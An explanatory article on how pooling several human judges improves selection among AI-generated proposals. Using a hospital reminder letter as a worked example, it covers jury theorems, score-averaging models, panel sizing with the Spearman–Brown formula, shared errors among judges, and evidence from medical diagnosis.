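# Pooling several human judges to select among AI proposals

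## What a panel of judges does when an AI supplies the options

Pooling judges means having several people assess the same options and then combining their assessments into one choice. Courts, examination boards and grant committees have long worked this way. The practice now has a new use because an AI system that can produce one plan, letter or design can produce many more at almost no extra cost, and someone has to choose among them.

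Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for 16 drafts of a letter reminding patients of their appointments. The outpatient manager reads them all and picks the seventh. Her deputy would have picked the twelfth. Both are careful readers, but at most one of them chose the draft that would bring in the most patients.

Sixteen is a realistic number of options, since the Habermas machine, an AI system that helps groups write a statement of their common ground, works with batches of that size. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model writes 16 statements, a second model predicts how each group member would rank them, and a simulated vote keeps one. The group members themselves then rank the winners from four such batches, so they see four of the 64 statements.

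The disagreement over the seventh and twelfth drafts is also realistic. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 human experts rated AI output on a five-point scale, and the average rank correlation between two experts was 0.158, where 0 means unrelated orderings and 1 means identical ones. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) found milder disagreement among human annotators who compared AI-generated research ideas two at a time. They gave the same verdict in only 44% of cases, but they held opposite preferences in only 10%. In most of their disagreements, one annotator preferred an idea and the other saw a tie. A person who must pick one draft out of 16 still has to break any tie at the top.

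People have long hoped that several judges might do better than one. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published an essay on majority decisions. It set out conditions under which a jury's majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts. The most famous example comes from the statistician Francis Galton, and Dietrich and List (2026) still open *Collective intelligence through aggregation* with it. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, sorted the 787 usable cards and reported that the middle guess, 1,207 lb, missed the true weight of 1,198 lb by less than one percent. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found copying errors. The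 middle guess was 1,208 lb, and the ox's weight and the average guess were both 1,197 lb. Taking the middle guess and taking the average are two aggregation rules, which are procedures for turning separate judgments into one. The hospital's task differs from both of these cases because it has 16 letters to choose from, whereas Condorcet's jurors chose between two verdicts and Galton's visitors estimated a number.

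### Measuring how well someone chooses

A *proposal*, or option, is one of the candidate outputs that the AI gives the judges. A *panel* is a group of people who judge the same proposals and whose judgments a rule combines into one choice. *Quality* is how good a proposal is by the standard the choice should serve, whether or not the judges can see it. For the reminder letter, quality is the share of patients who would turn up if the hospital sent that draft.

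The *selection gain* is how far the expected quality of the chosen proposal exceeds that of a proposal picked at random. The largest possible gain depends on how much the proposals differ in quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example in which four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick yields about 0.74 on average and a perfect judge picks the 0.90 answer, for a gain of about 0.16. With only the last three answers, even a perfect judge would gain almost nothing.

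For that reason it helps to measure the gain in standard deviations of quality, the usual yardstick for how widely values spread around their average. If quality follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), a perfect judge gains the following:

| Proposals to choose from | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge's gain, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 |

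Reading the same table backwards gives the *equivalent number of options*, which is how many proposals a perfect judge would need to match an imperfect judge's gain. Someone who reads 16 drafts and gains 0.85 has done as well as a perfect judge with three drafts.

### What goes into a judge's score

Suppose each judge gives each proposal a score, on paper or only in the head, and picks the highest. A simple model splits that score into three parts:

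score = quality + shared error + individual error

In symbols, judge *i* gives proposal *j* the score *x<sub>ij</sub>* = *q<sub>j</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>* + *e<sub>ij</sub>*. The shared error *s<sub>j</sub>* has no index for the judge because it is the same for all of them. For example, everyone at the hospital may overrate drafts with a warm, polished opening, which patients skip. The individual error *e<sub>ij</sub>* is specific to one judge and one draft, as when the deputy misreads a sentence in the fourth letter or is tired by the fifteenth. The model assumes that the three parts are unrelated and normally distributed. *Selecting the top-quality item through crowd scoring* (2015) similarly gives each item a quality and each worker a bias and a normally distributed error, and traces that error to a law of comparative judgment that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.

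Both kinds of error vary from proposal to proposal, and only errors that vary in this way can lead to a worse choice. If every visitor to Galton's show had guessed 100 lb too high, the average guess would have been 100 lb too high, however many visitors took part. But if the same visitors had been choosing the heaviest of 16 oxen, an extra 100 lb on every guess would not have changed the order of the oxen. Similarly, a manager who overrates all 16 letters equally will still pick the same letter.

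In *Noise*, Sibony, Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman distinguish "level noise", where one judge is harsher than another across the board, from "pattern noise", where two judges would rank the same cases differently. Level noise doesn't harm the choice among proposals, but pattern noise does.

Each judge needs to score the whole set. If the manager marks drafts 1 to 8 and the deputy marks 9 to 16, there is a good chance that the difference in their leniency will decide which half the winner comes from. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored separate recordings of an AI agent at work. The fortnight a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. A single correction for harshness would not have fixed the scores, because one reviewer's marks were 1.40 standard deviations lower on the agent's delays in responding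 but only 0.13 lower on the structure of its conversation.

Errors that cancel out when a judge compares options also make a common check on judges misleading. Landesberg had an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, score four answers to each of 5,000 questions, and compared the scores with reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, but only 0.27 among the four answers to a single question. Most of the variation, 74% in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference ratings, was between questions, since some questions drew good answers from everyone and some drew bad ones. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random pick, and captured 21% of the gain a perfect judge would have achieved. Validity, the correlation between scores and true quality, therefore has to mean the correlation *within* the set of proposals being compared.

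### Sixteen drafts and one judge

Suppose an AI supplies 16 proposals whose quality has a variance of 1 (the standard deviation squared), and each judge's errors have a total variance of 4. In version A of this example, all of the error is individual. In version B, 1 of the 4 units of variance is shared by all the judges and the other 3 are individual.

The judge's scores then have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, of which quality supplies a fifth. Her validity is the square root of that fifth, 0.447. The gain follows from a formula that *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) also uses to compare judges who face different numbers of candidates:

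selection gain = validity × standard deviation of quality × expected maximum

The expected maximum is the perfect judge's gain from the table, 1.77 for 16 proposals. She picks the draft with the highest score, and on average the highest of 16 scores is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean score. Much of that lead is luck, because a draft can score highest either because it is good or because the judge's error happened to favor it. On average, only 0.447 of the lead reflects quality, so the expected gain in quality is 0.447 × 1 × 1.77 = 0.79 standard deviations.

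If the drafts differ in patient attendance with a standard deviation of two percentage points, then on average the manager's choice brings in about 1.6 points more than a random draft, while the best of the 16 would bring in 3.5 points more. A perfect judge would gain about 1.6 points from just under three proposals. The manager picks the best draft between a fifth and a quarter of the time, compared with one in sixteen for a blind pick.

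Versions A and B give identical results for one judge, and you can't tell from her scores alone whether a colleague would make the same mistakes. If a second judge also reads the drafts, the two would pick the same letter about one time in nine in version A and about one time in five in version B. The judges in version B are no better at choosing. They agree more only because they share a mistake, which averaging cannot remove.

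The example is best taken as a plausible hard case, since easier tasks and better judges surely exist. In a McKinsey Quarterly interview, *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony said that about a quarter of a workplace performance rating reflects actual performance. That is close to the fifth assumed here, though some of the remainder is level noise, which would not harm a choice between options. Two judges' scores correlate at 0.2 in version A, close to the 0.158 among the experts who rated AI output. Landesberg's AI judge, at 0.27, was much less valid than the manager.

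### When disagreement is not error

All of this assumes that a proposal's quality is the same for everyone. The assumption is sound for the reminder letter, because the hospital could send out all 16 drafts and count how many patients turn up for each. Sibony gives the example of two doctors who give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of which is wrong. He defines noise as *unwanted* variability for this reason, and grants that people sometimes want judgments to vary.

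A table of scores doesn't show whether a judge has made an error or holds different values. Sibony and Sunstein concede that pattern noise, the kind that matters here, reflects people's values, preferences and tastes. If the deputy marks down every draft that mentions a fee for missed appointments, he may be misjudging how patients will react, or he may think it wrong to threaten sick people. Asking him again next week helps a little, because a judge who contradicts himself on the same draft has made an error at least once. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) builds on a similar idea, with a statistical model that separates a rater's stable responses from slips and from the distortion caused by forcing a single answer. But consistency doesn't prove that a score reflects a legitimate difference in values, because a judge can make the same mistake about what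 patients will do every time he is asked.

Whether the deputy's dissent is an error to average away depends on why the hospital wanted a panel. It may want to find the better letter, if that question has a right answer. It may want to represent people who want different things from the letter. Or it may want to make the decision accountable, so that the people affected can see who decided and why, and can object. Political theorists have long distinguished such aims. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) contrasts those who want a vote to "track the truth" with those who define a good outcome as one that a proper procedure produced, and it lists public transparency and a hearing for those affected among the procedural virtues.

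Evidence that a panel serves one of these aims is weak evidence that it serves the others. A panel that nearly always picks the letter with the highest attendance may do so by always outvoting the members who speak for patients with poor eyesight. Chooi and colleagues make this criticism of the Habermas machine, which is meant to find common ground but whose voting rule can override a minority to please a slight majority. A panel that matches the patients in age, income and language has a good claim to represent them, but its members may all be misled by the same polished opening. Publishing the judges' names and reasons gives patients someone to complain to, but it doesn't make the choice more accurate. Whether it gives people meaningful control over what the AI does is a harder question. Galton's crowd was accurate but entirely unaccountable, because nobody at the Plymouth show could have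 been asked to defend the estimate of 1,207 lb.

The mathematics of group judgment has the same limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) restricts such results to decisions that can be correct or incorrect by an outside standard, and sets aside participation rights and legitimacy. The restriction matters little with only two options because, as List and Goodin point out, nearly everyone then recommends majority voting, whether they care about truth or about procedure. With three or more options, the recommendations diverge. Because the AI supplies 16 drafts, the hospital has to decide what the panel is for before it can say which way of counting the votes is best.

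## How much independent judges add, and how many to use

Condorcet's jury theorem applies when a panel decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the theorem's two premises as competence and independence. Competence means that each judge picks the correct option with a probability above one half, which in the simplest version is the same for every judge. Independence means that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. If both premises hold, a panel with an odd number of members becomes more likely to be right as it grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

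Suppose the outpatient manager has narrowed the 16 drafts down to two, and each judge has a 60% chance of picking the one that would bring in more patients. All three members of a panel pick it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two of them pick it with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for other panels gives these figures:

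| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 84.6% |
| Majority is right, if each judge is right 40% of the time | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 15.4% |

The improvement in the 60% row comes from close votes. Adding two judges to an odd-sized panel changes its verdict only when the panel was split by one vote and both new judges vote against the majority. In these splits, all but one of the votes cancel out, so the majority is right as often as a single judge, 60% of the time. The new judges correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, a net gain of 4.8 percentage points. A single judge's verdict always has a one-vote margin, so going from one judge to three gains 4.8 points. Three judges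 split two to one in 72% of cases, so going to five gains 72% of 4.8 points, or 3.5. A panel of seven splits by one vote less than half the time, and adding two more judges gains only 2.3 points.

If each judge is right only 40% of the time, every added pair of judges makes the panel less accurate. The hospital would do better to ask one such judge than nine, and better still to toss a coin. Even careful judges can be right less than half the time on some kinds of drafts. If one draft opens warmly and the other is blunt but effective, most careful readers may prefer the wrong one, even if they judge other pairs of drafts well.

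Dietrich and List call assumptions of this kind very unrealistic, but some matter less than others. Judges can differ in competence, and a very large panel will still be almost certain to get the answer right as long as their chances of being right average more than one half. Independence is harder to achieve. In a handbook chapter on jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups are more reliable, but say the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises.

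### Averaging scores

Unlike a vote between two drafts, scores record how much better a judge thinks one draft is, and they work for any number of drafts. Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's result to scores by taking the median. If each judge has less than a 50% chance of overrating a draft and less than a 50% chance of underrating it, the median score becomes increasingly likely to be exactly right as the panel grows. The average is easier to analyze because it shows how much each extra judge contributes.

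Suppose *m* judges score every draft and the hospital averages their scores. Each score contains the same quality, so averaging leaves the variance of quality alone. The individual errors partly cancel. A sum of *m* unrelated errors has *m* times the variance of one error, and dividing the sum by *m* divides its variance by *m*<sup>2</sup>, so the variance of the average error is one *m*-th of a single judge's. With *σ<sub>q</sub>* for the standard deviation of quality and *σ<sub>e</sub>* for that of one judge's individual error, the correlation between average score and quality is

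validity = *σ<sub>q</sub>* / √(*σ<sub>q</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>e</sub>*<sup>2</sup>/*m*)

Multiplying the validity by *σ<sub>q</sub>* and the expected maximum (1.766 for 16 drafts) gives the selection gain, as it did for one judge.

In version A of the hospital example, where all error is individual, *σ<sub>q</sub>*<sup>2</sup> is 1 and *σ<sub>e</sub>*<sup>2</sup> is 4. If the manager saw only two randomly chosen drafts, she would prefer the better one about 65% of the time, which makes her slightly more accurate than the 60% judges above. The validity is 1/√(1 + 4/3) = 0.655 for three judges and 1/√(1 + 4/9) = 0.832 for nine.

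| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.447 | 0.655 | 0.745 | 0.832 | 0.889 | 0.928 |
| Selection gain, in standard deviations | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.64 |
| Equivalent number of options | just under 3 | just under 5 | 6 to 7 | just under 9 | 10 to 11 | about 12 |

So nine individually poor judges, pooled together, choose as well from 16 drafts as a perfect judge would from just under nine drafts. If each standard deviation is worth two percentage points of attendance, the panel's choice beats a random draft by 2.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the manager alone.

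Most of that improvement comes from the first few additions. If the hospital sends 10,000 reminders a year, adding a second judge brings in about 46 more patients in that time. The fourth judge brings in about 19, the ninth five or six, and the twenty-fifth about one. Whether a ninth judge is worth the afternoon they would spend reading depends on what a missed appointment costs. For a letter that goes out once to 200 people, two or three judges are probably enough.

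### Sizing a panel with a pilot

The hospital doesn't know these variances in advance, but it can measure how much its judges agree. *Reliability* is how closely one panel's scores would match those of another panel drawn the same way. For a panel of one, it is the expected correlation between two judges who score the same drafts. The usual estimate is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the drafts rather than disagreement between the judges.

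Suppose five judges score 30 drafts of the letter in a pilot. An analyst first subtracts each judge's average from that judge's scores, which removes differences in harshness. She then needs two numbers. *B* is the variance of the drafts' average scores, multiplied by the number of judges. *E* is the variance left over after she has also subtracted each draft's average, with the usual correction for having estimated those averages. For *n* pilot judges,

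intraclass correlation = (*B* − *E*) / (*B* + (*n* − 1)*E*)

In version A the drafts' average scores have a variance of 1 + 4/5 = 1.8, so *B* should be near 5 × 1.8 = 9, and *E* near 4. The estimate is (9 − 4)/(9 + 4 × 4) = 0.2, which is the true figure. If different judges score different drafts, the analyst should leave the judges' harshness in the scores and count it as error.

The next step is to predict the reliability of a larger panel from that of one judge. Call the single-judge figure *r*. Averaging *m* judges keeps the part of the variation on which they agree, *r*, and shrinks the rest to (1 − *r*)/*m*. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to the formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

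reliability of *m* judges = *mr* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Solving it for *m* gives the number of judges needed to reach a target reliability *R*, rounded up to a whole number:

*m* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

| Reliability of one judge | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges needed for a reliability of 0.75 | 57 | 27 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Judges needed for a reliability of 0.90 | 171 | 81 | 36 | 19 | 15 |

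The gain from selection rises smoothly past a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good". When all error is individual to each judge, validity is the square root of reliability, so a panel at 0.75 already achieves 87% of a perfect judge's gain. Raising reliability to 0.90 takes three times as many judges and increases that share to 95%.

*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) used this procedure to decide how many people should rate the creativity of drawings that AI agents had made from a fragment of a shape. It took the reliability of a single rater, 0.39, from an existing collection of 11,075 human drawings rated by a pool of 50 people. Reaching a pooled reliability of 0.75 therefore takes 3 × 0.61/0.39 = 4.7 raters, so five are enough. The collection had a median of eight ratings per drawing, which gives a pooled reliability of 0.84.

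Their own raters agreed less. A pilot with 30 drawings estimated the reliability of a single rater at 0.33, which would have called for seven raters. But an estimate from 30 drawings is imprecise, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.21, so they planned for that figure and collected 12 ratings per drawing. At the pilot's estimate, 12 ratings would have had a reliability of 0.85. In the main study, the 12 ratings reached 0.80, which by the formula corresponds to about 0.25 for a single rater. At that level, seven raters would have reached only 0.70.

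The drawings came from 14 AI models of very different ability, which inflates agreement, much as the differences between questions made Landesberg's AI judge look better than it was. To avoid this, the hospital's pilot should use drafts of one letter only.

Written reasoning resembles the hospital's letters more closely than drawings do. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analyzed a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which participants explained their predictions and other forecasters rated the usefulness of the explanations on a five-point scale. Among 850 pairs of raters who had at least 100 explanations in common, the average correlation was 0.33. Six such raters would have a combined reliability of 0.747, so a panel would need seven to reach 0.75. These raters were experienced, had forecast the same questions themselves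 and used a common checklist. The experts in the first example of disagreement, whose rankings of AI output correlated at 0.158, would need a panel of 16.

Karvetski and colleagues also had a record of which forecasts came true, which is usually unavailable. The explanations they analyzed had about 11 ratings each, which by the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average rating a reliability of roughly 0.85. Yet that average correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. The correlation was low partly because of luck, since a well-argued forecast can turn out wrong, and it rose to 0.40 when the researchers averaged over ten or more explanations by the same forecaster. But the raters also favored long explanations, and length was almost unrelated to accuracy. A pilot can't reveal such a preference if all the judges share it.

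### More judges or more proposals

An AI system writes another draft almost for free, so the scarce resource is the judges' reading time. Suppose the hospital can afford 48 readings, where one reading is one judge scoring one draft. It could have one judge read 48 drafts, or 12 judges read four. With the variances of version A, the expected gains are:

| Drafts | 48 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
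| Judges who read each draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Selection gain, in standard deviations | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

Both extremes waste effort. A lone judge with 48 drafts will often choose one that only looks good. Twelve judges with four drafts will choose very accurately, but from a set that probably contains nothing outstanding. The gain hardly changes between two and six judges, so the hospital doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

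If more readings are available, they should be used for both more judges and more drafts. With 144 readings, nine judges on 16 drafts gain 1.47, while six judges on 24 drafts gain 1.51. The calculation assumes that the additional drafts are as varied as the first ones, but an AI system's later attempts may be less varied.

Some research on evaluating AI systems gives advice that seems to conflict with this, usually because it has a different aim. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a study that paid crowd workers $0.004 per rating to rate images, to test explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. At most budgets, the expected error was lowest with two raters per image, or with one when the researchers combined the ratings with a machine's prior guess. A verdict on an explanation draws on many images, so raters' mistakes on individual images tend to average out.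 When a hospital sends out only one of 16 drafts of a letter, ratings of the other 15 can't correct a mistake about the winner.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best allocation depends on the objective, and that large budgets can favor labeling more items over relabeling the same ones. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) showed how much the objective can matter within one dataset. They simulated comparisons between two AI models on social media comments that people had rated for toxicity, and looked for the cheapest design that could tell the models apart. One rating per comment worked best for testing whether a model matched the most common label, while 20 worked best for testing whether it matched the whole spread of opinion.

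The figure of 20 depended on tracking who gave each rating. When Pandita and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a new person, nine per comment seemed to be enough. But raters bring the same habits to every item, so a thousand ratings from a few people contain less information than a thousand from many. They report that three to five ratings per item is usual in the field, often with no record of who gave each one.

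### Evidence from medicine

Doctors' diagnoses are a good test of pooling, because many doctors can read the same image and later tests can show who was right. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist had decided alone whether to recall the woman for further tests, and the researchers knew which women had cancer. For each group size up to 15, they drew 2,500 random groups of radiologists and combined each group's readings by a fixed rule.

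On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. The simplest rule for combining radiologists' decisions was a majority vote. Another, the quorum rule, recalls a woman when the share of radiologists who would recall her passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half. Groups of five recalled 86.1% of the women with cancer when the threshold was chosen to keep false alarms near the single-radiologist rate. When it was chosen to keep detection near that of a single radiologist, the share of women without cancer who were recalled fell to 22.6%. Under every rule the researchers tried, groups did better on average than their own best member. The benefit leveled off at around nine radiologists.

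The quorum rule can also help when judges fall below Condorcet's 50% requirement. If nine radiologists each spot only 40% of cancers and raise false alarms for 10% of healthy women, and their errors are independent, a majority vote would catch just 27% of the cancers. Recalling a woman whenever at least three of the nine want to would catch 77%, with false alarms for 5% of healthy women. Wolf and colleagues note that a quorum helps whenever its threshold (here, a third) lies between the radiologists' detection rate and their false-alarm rate.

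Ralf Kurvers led a follow-up study in 2016 on when a group beats its best member. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the researchers used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They tested a majority vote and a rule that adopts the most confident doctor's diagnosis. The groups beat their best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate, and if abilities differed too much, relying on the best diagnostician alone was better.

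By Condorcet's arithmetic, three independent doctors who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If one doctor is instead right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the average is still 70% and the majority is right 79% of the time, but the best doctor would do better alone because the two weaker ones can outvote her. Averaging scores can have the same problem. Adding a second independent judge with equal weight makes the result worse if the variance of her errors is more than three times that of the first judge's.

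That finding supports pooling when nobody knows who the best judge is. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a later study by Kurvers and colleagues of spine X-rays and MRI scans, draws the same conclusion, because its groups generally outperformed the average rater even when they lost to the best one. A hospital that has never checked its staff's predictions against attendance figures doesn't know which of them predicts best.

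Studies in other fields of medicine have found similar benefits. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* reports that three independent opinions were enough to outperform the best individual, and that accuracy stabilized at around ten. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined doctors' ranked lists of possible diagnoses on an online teaching platform. According to The Hospitalist, individuals were right in 62.5% of cases and groups of nine in 85.6%. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. The gain is probably large partly because there are many possible diseases, so doctors who are wrong tend to give different diagnoses, while those who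 are right give the same one. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) found a benefit among general practitioners too.

These researchers pooled answers that doctors had given alone instead of convening real panels. The doctors could not copy each other, but the results don't show how carefully a radiologist would read an image if she knew that eight colleagues were reading it too. Most of the studies also concern a yes-or-no decision with a known answer, which is closer to Condorcet's problem than to a choice among 16 letters.

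Even in this favorable setting, pooling judgments helped much less than it would have if the radiologists' errors had been independent. With independent errors, and with every cancer equally easy to spot and every healthy scan equally easy to clear, a simple majority of five would have recalled 91% of the women with cancer and only 21% of those without. Wolf and colleagues' groups of five could reach 86% detection with false alarms unchanged, or 23% false alarms with detection unchanged, but not both at once. This is probably because some tumors are hard for anyone to see and some harmless shadows look alarming to everyone, so the fifth radiologist often repeats the other four's mistake.

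## Why errors that judges share limit the gain

In version B of the hospital example, the judges have one of their four units of error variance in common, because all of them overrate drafts with a warm, polished opening. That overrating is in every score and therefore in the average too. With *σ<sub>s</sub>* for the standard deviation of the shared error, the formula for validity gains a term that does not depend on *m*:

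validity = *σ<sub>q</sub>* / √(*σ<sub>q</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>s</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>e</sub>*<sup>2</sup>/*m*)

For nine judges this gives 1/√(1 + 1 + 3/9) = 0.655, the same validity that three judges reach in version A. As the panel grows, the last term shrinks toward zero, and validity approaches *σ<sub>q</sub>* / √(*σ<sub>q</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>s</sub>*<sup>2</sup>). In version B, validity therefore stays below 1/√2 = 0.707 however many judges the hospital asks.

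| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, version A | 0.447 | 0.655 | 0.745 | 0.832 | 0.928 | 1 |
| Validity, version B | 0.447 | 0.577 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 0.687 | 0.707 |
| Selection gain, version B | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Equivalent number of options, version B | just under 3 | just under 4 | 4 to 5 | just under 5 | 5 to 6 | just under 6 |

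If each standard deviation of quality raises attendance by two percentage points, the draft chosen by nine judges raises it 2.3 points more than a random draft in version B, compared with 2.9 in version A. Even an unlimited panel in version B would gain only 2.5 points. With 10,000 reminders a year, adding the second judge brings in about 31 more patients, and adding the ninth brings in only about two.

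It helps to look at why the winning draft got the highest score. A draft can score well because it is good, because everyone overrates it, or because individual errors happened to favor it. In version B, the winner's lead over the average draft breaks down like this:

| Source of the winner's lead | One judge | Nine judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Shared error | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
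| Individual error | 2.37 | 0.39 | 0 |

A larger panel averages out the luck in the scores, so it gets better at finding good letters. It also gets better, at the same rate, at finding letters with warm openings, because the average score can't separate quality from shared error and the two vary equally in this example.

Once a panel has several members, reducing the shared error increases the gain more than adding people does. If the hospital halved the variance of the shared error and kept nine judges, the gain would be 1.30, which is more than an unlimited panel would achieve with the original error. One way to reduce the shared error is to recruit judges who make different mistakes.

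Shared error also changes the best way to divide the judges' reading time. With 144 readings, six judges on 24 drafts did well in version A. In version B, the same 144 readings gain 1.29 with three judges on 48 drafts and 1.16 with nine judges on 16 drafts. Additional judges would mostly repeat what the first three said, so the hospital should use the readings on more drafts, provided the extra drafts are as varied as the rest.

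### The effective number of judges

The *error correlation*, written *ρ*, is the correlation between two judges' errors across the drafts. In this model it equals the shared part of the error variance, which is one quarter in version B. The sum of *n* judges' errors contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each of which is *ρ* times one judge's error variance. Dividing by *n*<sup>2</sup> gives the variance of the average error:

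one judge's error variance × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

If the errors were independent, the average over *k* judges would have an error variance of one *k*-th of a single judge's. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the *effective number of judges*:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges in version B are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3 independent ones. As the number of judges *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, which is 4 here. Validity in version B therefore cannot exceed 0.707, which is the validity of four judges in version A.

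| Error correlation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges are worth | 9 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited judges are worth | no limit | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between judges' errors, which would be hard to notice in a small pilot, makes a panel of nine less accurate than seven judges whose errors are independent.

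The formula needs the correlation between the judges' *errors*. People can easily use the correlation between their *scores* by mistake, because it can be calculated from a table of scores alone and the Spearman–Brown formula for reliability has the same denominator. In version A, two judges' scores correlate at 0.2 because both judges respond to quality, but their errors don't correlate at all. If the hospital put 0.2 in the formula, it would conclude that its nine independent judges were worth only 3.5 independent judges. Calculating the error correlation requires knowing how good the drafts actually are.

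Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose estimation errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that dependent sources carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". A later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), set out to explain the intuition behind this surprising result. Survey statisticians use a version of the same formula, because interviewing ten people from one household gives a pollster less information than interviewing ten strangers.

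In 1992, K. K. Ladha studied the equivalent problem for votes. He showed that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds if the average correlation between pairs of voters is small enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his model among those that use these pairwise correlations to describe how voters influence one another.

### Majority votes on misleading questions

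Suppose the hospital often has to choose between two drafts. In 20% of these pairs, one draft opens warmly and the other is blunt but effective, and each judge has a 30% chance of picking the better one. In the other 80%, each judge is right 67.5% of the time. Overall, each judge is right 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 67.5% = 60% of the time, as in the earlier example of independent votes.

Condorcet's theorem applies to each kind of pair separately. As the panel grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% on the ordinary pairs and zero on the misleading ones, because most judges favor the wrong draft on the misleading pairs and a large panel reliably reproduces that preference. The majority can therefore never be right more than 80% of the time.

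| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges, each right 60% of the time | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Same average, but 20% of pairs mislead everyone | 60.0% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 71.4% | 77.6% | 80% |

The difference is hard to see in small panels. With five judges, the two rows are less than a percentage point apart, so a hospital that had tried panels of three and five could easily expect a panel of 25 to be right 85% of the time.

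Keeping the judges apart doesn't solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes can be statistically dependent even when the voters don't affect one another. A secret ballot stops judges from copying each other, but common causes still link their votes. Judges may see the same misleading evidence, share a language and concepts, or sit in the same hot and noisy room. The hospital's judges could read the drafts in separate buildings and all still be misled by the same opening.

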